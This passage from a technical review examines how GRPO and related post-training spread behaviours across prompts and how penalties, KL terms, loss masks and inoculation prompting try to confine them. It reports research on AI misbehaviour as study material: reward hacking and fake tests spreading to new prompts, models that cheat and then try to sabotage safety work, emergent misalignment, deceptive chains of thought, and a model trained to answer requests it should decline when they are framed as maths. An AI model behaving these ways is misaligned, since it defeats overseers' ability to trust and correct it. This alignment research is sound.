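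In one series of runs that varied the number of operations per problem, pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations and GRPO rewarded problems with 11 to 14. The models also got better at problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage contained. In the most favourable setting, the share of these problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by more than 22 percentage points. GRPO improved the model's predictions less on test problems whose number of operations was further from the rewarded range.

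Another series varied the story. Most pretraining problems were about animals in zoos, and a small share were about teachers in schools. The table shows how the models did on school problems after GRPO:

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in GRPO | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1%, with two operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, with two operations | 50% | Large gains, even at 20 operations |
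| 1%, with two operations | 10% | Large gains, over 76 points in 128 attempts |
| 1%, with two operations | None, or 1% | Minimal gains |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial gains |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs only about 1 per cent exposure to a new context in pretraining for GRPO to extend a skill to it. They did not test any share between 0.1 and 1 per cent, so the threshold could be lower. The finding is also more about learning from reward than about spillover, because half of the GRPO problems in those runs were about schools, the new context.

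Only the last two rows describe models that earned little or no reward on school problems, and they suggest a different condition for transfer. Having seen a few school problems of every length helped a model that practised only on zoo problems, but having seen many short ones didn't. The longer problems may have taught the network to represent the steps of a long school problem much like those of a long zoo problem, so an update for one also affected the other.

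In the reverse case, when Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on school problems alone, performance on zoo problems remained stable. But these models are tiny and can only do arithmetic, so the thresholds and this stability may not hold for a general chat model.

### Languages that never earned a reward

A model can also learn a method that carries over to new material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave models each sentence to translate along with dictionary entries, translated example sentences and passages from grammar books. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL penalty, and copies of both using supervised fine-tuning on reference translations. The GRPO reward was chrF, a score for how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

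The training languages were four varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland, and seven other languages with little written material. The tests included two further varieties of Romansh and five languages that didn't appear in the training: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. (The paper calls these five unrelated to the training languages, but Kachin belongs to the same large family as Japhug, and Wolof to the same one as Gyeli, both of which were in the training set.) On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores were:

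| Test | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, GRPO | Llama, untuned | Llama, SFT | Llama, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh varieties in the training | 34.1 | 60.2 | 51.6 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 47.7 |
| Other Romansh varieties | 32.0 | 54.6 | 47.9 | 28.6 | 49.7 | 44.1 |
| Five new languages | 18.3 | 9.2 | 26.8 | 14.1 | 8.7 | 23.9 |
| Five new languages, no reference material | 13.4 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 11.6 |

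GRPO added 17 points to Qwen's score on the training varieties, 16 on their close relatives and 8 on the new languages. Fine-tuning added more on Romansh but halved the score on the new languages. Šnajdr and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stored word pairs from the training languages in the weights, while GRPO taught the model to use the material in the prompt.

Another comparison supports this. A Qwen model trained with GRPO without the reference material scored 28 when translating from English into Kalamang with the material available at test time. The untuned model scored 26, and the model trained with the material scored 35, so most of the gain required training with the material.

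Šnajdr and colleagues also write that GRPO's advantage on new languages appears only when the prompt contains the material. Their results support this for Qwen but not for Llama, since the GRPO-trained Llama scored about four points above the untuned model even without the material. Some of that gain could come from following the answer format more reliably, because an answer earned nothing if the program couldn't extract a translation from it. The GRPO and fine-tuned models also differed in more than the reward. The fine-tuned models learned to reproduce reference translations, while the GRPO models could write out their reasoning first.

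### From health conversations to programming

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested transfer between tasks that look nothing alike. They had a language model write conversations that call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, in one of twelve domains. Each conversation has its own scoring criteria. In one, the user can't find a study of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the model cited earlier, and responses score higher if they withdraw the claim without inventing new sources. The main text doesn't name the model or the algorithm, so the results may not come from group-relative training.

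For the narrowest test, they replaced 5 per cent of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with health conversations of this kind. The baseline run had the same starting model and the same amount of computing, but used ordinary data throughout. They then compared the two models on 19 tests unrelated to health. The model with the health conversations did better on 17 of them, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19. After correction for multiple testing, 14 of the gains were statistically significant, and so was one loss. Four of the results, with higher scores meaning better behaviour, were:

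| Test | Baseline | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Not deceiving in the chain of thought | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 84.0 | 87.7 |

Beneficial training also transferred to other domains. A model trained on the beneficial conversations, excluding those on health and science, improved on health and mental-health tests about as much as a model trained on all twelve domains.

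To check whether the reward or the conversations caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the conversations from all twelve domains but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. This is strong evidence that the reward mattered in the twelve-domain run. The health-only run had no such control, so part of its effect could in principle come from adding health conversations of any kind.

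Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the model trained on all domains refused 23.9 per cent of requests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But on prompts that neither model refused, it still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 tests.

The models could also have learned to recognise tests. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points over all 53 evaluations. The improvement therefore extends to prompts that resemble ordinary use, but it is smaller there.

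The error bars reflect variation between test answers, not between training runs, so they don't show how much two runs would differ by chance. The model trained on all domains also scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, a gain that is hard to attribute to training on truthfulness. The helpfulness run stayed close to the baseline on its ten tests, which suggests that chance differences there were small, but one extra run is weak evidence.

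### When reward hacking comes with wider misbehaviour

Rewarding bad behaviour in one domain may also worsen behaviour in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks during pretraining, then ran reinforcement learning in environments with exploitable flaws. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the flaws, including trying to sabotage safety work.

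The other misbehaviour appeared when the cheating did, whereas it should have built up gradually if training had merely worn down the model's good behaviour. This timing doesn't prove that the cheating caused the rest, because a third change could have caused both. The pretraining step also limits the conclusion, because it taught these models about reward hacks before they had a chance to try one. In the LeetCode experiment with GRPO, Zhao and colleagues counted only fake tests, so their result shows that an exploit can spread to other prompts but not that other misbehaviour comes with it.

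Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can also have such broad effects, known as emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its score fell by 46 points on their alignment questions and by 35 points on a health benchmark. A model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on beneficial traits lost only 7 points on the alignment questions, though it lost 31 on the health benchmark. Whether narrow bad training spreads therefore depends on what the model learned before. The first model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the protection could come from any long run of it rather than from training on beneficial traits.

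### A preference carried by scores alone

In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's trait from data that don't mention the trait. In earlier experiments, a student model fine-tuned on number sequences written by a teacher model picked up the teacher's preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) asked whether a judge's scores could also pass on a trait in GRPO, where the student trains only on its own outputs.

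The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had either been instructed to love one animal or been fine-tuned to prefer it. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list, except that lists containing an animal's name got the lowest score in the group. The student never received the judge's instruction. Training lasted 80 steps and included a KL penalty.

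Such training changes a student for many reasons unrelated to animals. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs from the same weights, one under a judge that preferred, say, elephants and one under a judge that preferred tigers. Let B be the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions about the student's preferences. Transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes in B:

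$$S=\tfrac12\big(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\big)$$

For small steps, the change in B under either judge follows from the coupling formula:

$$\Delta B\approx\eta\sum_i A_i\,k_i$$

Aᵢ is the advantage of list i, and kᵢ is the inner product of the list's gradient with the gradient of B. It measures how much B rises when list i becomes more likely. A group of four lists with invented numbers shows how a preference can pass through:

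| List | k | Advantage, elephant judge | Advantage, tiger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.385 | +1.296 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.402 | +0.491 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.491 | −0.402 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.296 | −1.385 |
| Sum of advantage × k | | −1.61 | −1.97 |

The two judges rank the lists in the same order and give them nearly the same advantages, because both mostly reward lists that the model would give a high probability anyway. Both students move towards "tiger", but the one with the elephant judge moves less, so S is positive, at 0.18 before multiplication by the step size. Kim and Choi found the same pattern in most of their experiments. Both students moved the same way, and their common movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the difference between them. A positive result therefore doesn't mean that training increased a student's preference for elephants.

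Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, of which 46 produced enough valid lists. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 combinations at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent, always in the judge's direction. Six of the 17 used only numbers. The effects were small. An S of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed by 7 per cent between the two students, and the largest significant value, 0.082, corresponds to 18 per cent. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations, the choice of animal shifted in two, but neither shift was significant after correction for multiple testing.

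### What the scores carried

The lists did contain some traces of the judges' animals. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and to numbers that were larger or smaller depending on the animal. Much of this had nothing to do with liking the animal, since judges told to hate it kept largely the same preferences among numbers. Kim and Choi retrained six combinations with different instructions. The preference moved towards the judge's animal in five of them when the judge was told to love it, in three when it was told to hate it, and in two when it had only read about it.

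To test whether the difference between judges caused the transfer, Kim and Choi split each score into the average of the two judges' scores and a remainder, then trained on the average alone. Both students in a pair then receive the same reward, so they can differ only by chance and S must average zero. The transfer therefore had to disappear, and it did in both combinations they tried, which confirms that the measurement picks up only the effect of the difference between judges. The policy still moved as far as before, which shows that the shared part of the score causes almost all of its movement.

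Other interventions are more informative because they could have failed. Transfer still occurred when fixed ranks replaced the eight scores, so the order of the lists is enough to produce it. In one setting, Kim and Choi also trained students with eight judges that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Transfer tended to be larger when the judge's preferences agreed more closely with k before training, with a correlation of 0.65.

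Transfer also depended on the judge being a copy of the student's starting model. None of the 46 combinations with judges from the other model family reached significance, nor did any of 16 combinations with 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family. All these judges showed a preference in their scores, but for different lists, and favouring those lists hardly changed the student's own preference. Using an unrelated model as the judge should therefore reduce this kind of transfer, at least for small students and short runs.

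### Transfer in the wrong direction

The judge determines which lists get higher advantages, but the student's weights determine k. If the judge favours lists with a low k, the student's preference moves away from the judge's. With Llama as the student, two elephant–tiger combinations had negative estimates (−0.041 and −0.039), though neither was statistically significant. One of these negative estimates disappeared when Kim and Choi reworded the judge's instruction without changing its meaning.

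Transfer was clearer when the judge preferred a style of answering rather than an animal. The students still wrote only words or numbers in training, and in the tests they described their own style. Of twelve combinations, each with 40 pairs of students, six showed significant transfer at the end of training. Four shifted towards the judge's preference, most strongly for a Qwen student whose judge preferred harsh answers. The other two shifted away from it. Qwen students that wrote numbers for a judge that preferred rude answers described themselves as less rude than their partners did, with a standardised effect size of −0.57. With a judge that preferred persuasive answers, the effect size was −0.41.

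Both of these began in the judge's direction and reversed during training. Updates change the student's weights and therefore k, so a list that raised the preference at the start may lower it later. A measurement before training is therefore an unreliable guide to the outcome. In the animal experiments, the combination with the best initial alignment between the judge's scores and k showed almost no transfer. The changes in manner were also slight. Where the answers shifted in the judge's direction, implied choices shifted by at most one percentage point.

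### Shared skills, a shared persona or weakened earlier training

The coupling formula is consistent with all these effects but doesn't explain why two particular tasks are coupled. The simplest explanation for the arithmetic and translation results is that the tasks share a skill. The rewarded and unrewarded tasks need the same operations, the gains shrink as the tasks become less alike, and transfer in Zhang and colleagues' models depended on what pretraining had covered.

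Even health conversations and programming could share a skill, because withdrawing an unsupported medical claim and reporting that a coding task is impossible both require admitting a limit. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may involve the same tendencies as the training data, and consider this overlap part of their hypothesis.

A broader explanation is that training changes the persona the model adopts across tasks. The best evidence for this comes from reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that they reduced the wider misbehaviour with an intervention similar to inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to misbehave during training. A model that cheats with permission still learns how to cheat, so a shared skill wouldn't predict the reduction. The reduction makes more sense if the model carries over to other tasks the persona of someone who cheats without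 permission.

The evidence from alignment tests in general is weaker. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was only 0.107. One common factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variance, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Later models may also be better at many things, which would produce some correlation without any shared persona.

Neither a shared skill nor a transferred persona explains subliminal transfer well. Writing a list of numbers exercises no skill that helps a model choose between elephants and tigers. If a persona had passed from judge to student, the effect should not depend on shared letters or reverse halfway through training. Kim and Choi describe the link as an accidental compatibility between the judge's incidental preferences and the student's gradient. The effects are small, which fits that description.

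Further training can also weaken what a model learned earlier, whatever the new reward is. Something like this happened in Šnajdr and colleagues' study, where fine-tuned models translated into new languages worse than untuned ones. Such weakening can't explain why the health conversations improved behaviour, or why the same conversations with a helpfulness reward had no significant effect. But the baseline in the health study went through equally long reinforcement learning, so the comparison wouldn't show any weakening common to both runs. To detect it, researchers would also have to test the model before reinforcement learning and compare it with models trained for the same time on several unrelated rewards.

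## What keeps the change confined?

A developer who finds an unwanted habit can stop rewarding it, as OpenAI did with creature words. That doesn't help if the developer wants the habit under one instruction, or if nobody has noticed it. In those cases, developers can penalise the behaviour where they don't want it, keep the whole policy close to an earlier version, give credit to fewer tokens, or change the instructions used during training.

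### Penalising the behaviour outside its place

Rewarding a habit under one prompt does not discourage it under others. To confine the habit, developers can add those other prompts to the training and penalize it there.

In the simplified model from the goblin case, a word's logit is b + ws. A push under the rewarded prompt raises b by δ and w by sδ, so the logit rises by (1 + s²)δ with the prompt and by δ without it. An equal and opposite push without the prompt lowers b by δ and doesn't change w. After both pushes, the logit is s²δ higher with the prompt and unchanged without it.

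The opposing push therefore slows learning under the rewarded prompt too. If s is 1, learning is half as fast. If s is 0.3, because the prompt has only a weak effect on the network, learning is about one twelfth as fast. There is still a rise of ss′δ under a third prompt that shares some features with the rewarded one and has strength s′.

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b in this way, using GRPO. Each request appeared twice, once as written and once restated as a mathematics problem. A judge model scored how fully each answer delivered what the request asked for. For requests the model should decline, the reward was this score when the request was restated as a mathematics problem and the negative of this score when it appeared as written. For borderline and everyday requests, the reward was the score itself in both forms. Training took 60 steps, each with 64 prompts and 16 answers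 per prompt.

They then tested 313 new requests in five forms. The rate rose from 8 to 82 per cent on mathematical versions and rose somewhat on requests restated as programming tasks. It hardly rose on plain requests, requests that began with "Hypothetically", or requests restated as a scene in a story. Training had never used the programming form, so that rise is spillover to a similar style, as the term ss′δ would predict.

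Under GRPO, such a penalty mainly corrects the behaviour after it has leaked into answers to plain requests. Before training, the model declined every plain request in the test. If all 16 answers to a prompt are refusals with the same score, the group has zero variance and the penalty has no effect. If the behaviour leaks into 1 per cent of plain answers, 15 per cent of groups contain at least one such answer, and at 5 per cent, 56 per cent of groups do. A single such answer among 15 refusals with equal scores gets an advantage of −3.87 if the code divides by the standard deviation.

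The result is weaker evidence for the penalty than it looks. Each of Khursheed and colleagues' six reward schemes discourages answers to the plain requests, so we can't tell from these runs how far the behaviour would have spread otherwise. The plain requests also started from a very low rate, and a small rise from such a rate doesn't prove that the odds barely changed. Going from 8 to 82 per cent multiplies the odds by about 52. If the plain rate had started at 0.1 per cent and its odds had grown by the same factor, it would have reached only 5 per cent. In Zhao and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, nothing penalised the fake tests outside the training prompt, and they spread to every prompt tested, but that was a different model and a different behaviour.

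The method doubles the number of prompts, and developers have to know which behaviour to penalise. A stricter reward on the other prompts also slowed the intended learning on mathematical versions. When a judge scored responses to the other prompts against written rules, the rate on mathematical versions was 67 per cent after 60 steps, rather than 82 per cent.

The penalty covers only the behaviour it scores. After this training, gpt-oss-20b lied more often on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and took harmful actions more often in simulated office tasks. An opposing reward given in one context can also fail to change behaviour in another. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models in programming environments where cheating was possible, and mixed in conversations that rewarded following the rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. The conversations made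 up about a quarter of the sampled text, but the models cheated just as much on new programming tasks.

### What a KL penalty covers

A KL penalty needs no list of unwanted behaviours. In its standard form, training maximises

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{training}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

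Here r is the reward and x is a training prompt. The KL divergence is the log-probability of an answer y under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, averaged over answers sampled from the policy. Both parts of the formula average over training prompts only, so answers to any other prompt can change without adding to the penalty.

On the training prompts, the penalty limits how much a given reward can change the policy. If nothing else restricts the policy, the best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With DeepSeek's β of 0.04, a feature that adds 0.044 to the reward can become about three times as common relative to the alternatives (exp(0.044/0.04) ≈ 3). This holds whether the feature was common or rare to begin with, so a small preference in the reward is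 enough to triple the frequency of a rare word.

The penalty also doesn't change what share of the habit reaches other prompts. In the model with b and w, every push under the rewarded prompt, whether from the reward or the penalty, moves b and w in the ratio 1 to s. The penalty makes the total change smaller, but the share that reaches other prompts is still 1/(1 + s²). If s is 1 and a word becomes three times as common under the rewarded prompt, it becomes about 1.7 times as common under other prompts.

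Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the same criticism for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. They argue that protecting an earlier task requires a penalty on that task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{earlier task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

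This version also averages over answers from the old policy, so it keeps counting behaviours that the new policy no longer produces. Luo and colleagues prove that the average reward on the earlier task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length in tokens and D̄ the average divergence per token. The guarantee is loose. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, keeping the change below 10 percentage points requires a D̄ of no more than 0.00002.

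They tested the usual penalty by training models that read both images and text on five tasks in turn, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. The results for the model with 4 billion parameters were:

| Method | Average accuracy just after each task | Average accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
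| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

At this size, the penalty cut the loss from 10.9 to 6.5 points and lowered performance on new tasks by less than one point. Luo and colleagues nevertheless write that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. They report no consistent gain in final accuracy across the three sizes they tested.

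CPO, their own method, needs no data from earlier tasks. After each task it marks the weights that moved most, and during later tasks it penalises further movement of those weights. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2, so the choice of weights mattered. CPO protects what earlier tasks taught, but it may not keep a rare verbal tic rare, because earlier tasks may not have trained the weights involved.

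Developers can also apply the penalty directly to prompts where they want no change, as Zhao and colleagues did for answers without a system prompt. The penalty confined goblins in supervised fine-tuning, but in GRPO it removed the fake tests even under the training prompt. The ordinary KL penalty also removed the fake tests, and it kept less of the gain in accuracy.

### Training on the policy's own answers

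Even without a KL penalty, GRPO may limit how far the model changes because it trains on-policy, meaning on answers that the policy wrote itself. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses texts from other sources, which can push the model towards answers it would almost never have written.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training tends toward solutions close to the starting model. Suppose a policy gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and B and C are correct. If we keep only correct samples, B gets two thirds of the probability and C one third. The divergence from the starting policy is then −log 0.45 = 0.80, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. Training on texts that always use C leads to a divergence of −log 0.15 = 1.90.

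They proved that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training ends at this closest solution. Real training only approximates it. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that, under plain gradient ascent, the more common of two equally good answers increases its lead over the other. In this example, that would move the endpoint towards always choosing B, with a divergence of up to 1.20, still well below 1.90.

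In the experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They ran both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning with many different settings and measured how much the model lost on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO lost almost nothing and fine-tuning lost a good deal. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the result. (Luo and colleagues describe the paper as giving the penalty part of the credit, but this conflicts with the setup.)

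One experiment compared four methods on the science questions to separate the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of using wrong answers. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. These results support the explanation that on-policy sampling limits forgetting.

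They also propose a general law that a trained model's divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. A curve based on this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71 per cent in the language models. Fine-tuning the small network on labels chosen to minimise the divergence led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

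Later studies mostly find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, but they cast doubt on the law linking forgetting to divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less divergence and less forgetting with GRPO, but the correlation between the two was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the fine-tuned one, even though its outputs had diverged further. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared runs that had drifted almost equally far by another measure and found very different amounts of forgetting. That experiment was small, and its reinforcement learning run improved performance on the trained task by only 2.4 points.

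The most direct challenge comes from Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities, rather than reinforcement learning. This let them vary whether the student or the teacher wrote the training texts while keeping everything else the same. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher, which was five times as large. Who wrote the texts made little difference, and in a finer comparison on arithmetic puzzles, students trained on the teacher's texts usually forgot slightly less.

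Different effective step sizes could therefore explain part of the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing the best trade-offs from many settings of each method. Still, in the distillation study, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting under the best-performing objective, with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained task.

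On-policy sampling also protects only behaviours that the policy still samples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that batches can miss an old behaviour once it has become rare. If the behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, a batch of 1,024 answers has a 36 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Batches never contain examples from prompts outside the training set.

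Most of these studies measured lost abilities, and a habit can spread without lowering any benchmark score. On-policy sampling didn't stop the fake tests or the name Alice from spreading. Piskorz and colleagues did measure style, and found that the student copied less of the teacher's incidental style when they combined the student's own texts with one of their two objectives.

### Finer credit and loss masks

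A penalty or a lower learning rate limits useful changes as well as incidental ones. Finer-grained credit assignment is meant to separate the two within an answer by giving each step or segment its own advantage.

Suppose the policy writes "let me see" and solves the problem 25 per cent of the time, with or without the phrase. Training code could test whether the phrase helped by sampling n continuations from just before it and n from just after it, then using the difference in success rate as the phrase's advantage. The true difference is zero, but the estimate has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/n), which is 0.22 for eight continuations and 0.04 for 256. Under ordinary GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the phrase gets an advantage of +0.75 when the answer is right and −0.25 when it is wrong, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. Eight continuations on each side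 therefore halve the noise, but they require 16 extra samples for a single phrase.

Methods that need less compute are less precise. The step-by-step version in *DeepSeekMath* still credits an opening phrase for everything that follows it, and only later text is unaffected by the scores of earlier steps. Cheng and colleagues tested keeping each question's rollouts in the same gradient step. This batching change needs no extra samples, but it only helps opposing updates cancel and doesn't measure what a phrase contributed.

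A loss mask sets the advantage of chosen tokens to zero. Developers routinely mask text that the model didn't write, such as search results. If they mask an incidental word in the model's own answers, its probability can still change, because the mask removes only the word's own term from the coupling formula. Every other token still affects the word through the shared weights. In the earlier example, "therefore" appeared in a wrong answer, where its own term was −0.28 and the other occurrences added +0.91, for a total of +0.62. Masking that one occurrence raises the total to +0.91, so the word's probability there increases more than it would without the mask.

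Masking "therefore" in all eight answers would remove the strongest influences on that word, since identical words affect each other most, but updates for other words would still change the layers they share with it. This effect can be large. In Yang and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, the probabilities of likely tokens changed more when the update used only rare tokens than when it used only likely ones.

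Masks can also miss text that should be protected. In the search-agent experiments, the mask on retrieved text worked as intended, but training still penalized good search queries in failed attempts because of the final answer.

Normalising each of an answer's rewards separately allows them to be applied to different tokens. A language score could apply only to the reasoning, for example, and a format score only to the tags. But separate normalisation also changes how much each reward counts. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, suppose that one correct answer and three wrong ones earn a bonus of 0.1 for playfulness. If the code adds the rewards before normalising, the advantages of the four playful answers sum to +0.46. If it normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, they sum to +4, because a bonus that half the answers earn becomes an advantage of +1 or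 −1 whatever its original size. Developers who use separate normalisation therefore have to apply the weight of 0.1 after normalising, which reduces the sum to +0.4.

The evidence that finer credit assignment restrains changes in style is mostly theoretical. In the closest test, Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty on correct steps in wrong answers, but they measured accuracy, not whether incidental wording changed less. Even perfect credit assignment would leave the coupling between prompts in place, so it can't by itself stop a habit that was actually rewarded from spreading to other prompts.

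### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt but not the reward or the loss. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before deployment. They hope the behaviour stays tied to the instruction while everything else the model learns carries over.

The softmax gradient suggests why this could work in supervised fine-tuning. If an instruction raises the probability of the behaviour's first word from 0.05 to 0.90, the push on that word's logit falls from 0.95 to 0.10, so training on it should change the weights much less. In GRPO, the covariance rule implies that a behaviour gets no net push if the instruction brings it out in every answer. If every answer also earns full reward, the group's rewards have zero variance and provide no learning signal.

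Anthropic has reported using the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misbehaviour that came with reward hacking, but Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partially protected against reward hacking itself. The result was similar when Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO with a prompt that permitted the fake tests. The fake tests became rarer under all four test prompts but stayed common, and the gain in accuracy disappeared.

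Most of the detailed results come from supervised fine-tuning. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answers in French written entirely in capitals. With plain inoculation, the unwanted trait still appeared under unrelated prompts, and the models learned less of the wanted trait.

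### Has the trait only become tied to the prompt?

Both problems fit the objection that the method may work because the instruction is always present in training and missing later, whatever the instruction says. A model can learn to show all the traits it picked up in training only when the training prompt is present. The unwanted trait then seems to disappear in tests with other prompts, and the wanted trait fades with it. Africa and Holmes cite earlier work that attributes part of the effect to the mere presence of a fixed training prompt.

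An instruction can confine a trait without naming it. In the goblin experiments, after fine-tuning under three distinctive roles, goblins appeared almost only under the training prompt, although the role descriptions didn't ask for them. So when a training prompt does name the trait, a low rate under other prompts isn't evidence that naming it confined the trait. A fair comparison would include a run with an irrelevant prompt of similar length.

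Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing a small number of clean texts, which showed only the wanted trait, with many different ordinary prompts, while all other texts kept the inoculation instruction. The clean texts made up 5 per cent of the data, and repeating them raised their share of training to 25 per cent.

In all six combinations of models and traits, this stratified version reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, and on average it kept more of the wanted one. Plain inoculation with the same repeated texts did less well, so the prompts mattered as well as the repetition. The method depends on the clean examples being free of the unwanted trait. When texts with that trait were included by mistake, it appeared much more often under ordinary prompts. Mistakenly leaving clean texts among the inoculated ones did little harm.

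### The leftover trigger

Even with the stratified version, a user can bring out the unwanted trait by writing the training instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this trigger by also pairing the instruction with some clean texts. The trait then faded roughly in proportion to the share of clean texts. When half of the texts were clean, about half of the effect remained.

Africa and Holmes tested the trigger on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, again with supervised fine-tuning. After stratified inoculation, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12 to 32 per cent of the time, in the comparisons where the original model didn't already follow the instruction. They also cite a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that sentences of a similar form can set off the trait even when they mean the opposite.

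Their remedy replaces the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first teach an otherwise frozen model what the token means, then use it as the inoculation prompt and delete the token before deployment. Afterwards, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time. For a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, the rate fell from 32 to 0.1 per cent.

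One of the three models lost part of the wanted trait, and the method failed for flattery and harassment. It also hides the unwanted trait without removing it. An automated search with access to the models' weights found prompts that brought the unwanted trait back almost as strongly in Gemma as under ordinary stratified inoculation, and about half as strongly in OLMo. The search did not bring it back in Qwen.

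Another method, GRAFT, sends the updates from flagged texts into extra weights and deletes those weights before deployment. It addresses the shared weights more directly than changing the prompt does, and the unwanted trait appeared less often than with the new token. But two of the three models kept less of the wanted trait, and developers have to know which texts to flag.

### How well each restraint is supported

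The ratings below concern spillover. A method with a weak rating can still be useful for raising accuracy or keeping training stable.

| Restraint | Spillover it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing reward outside the condition | Rewarded behaviour that appears under other prompts | Moderate: GRPO, but one model, one behaviour and no run without the penalty |
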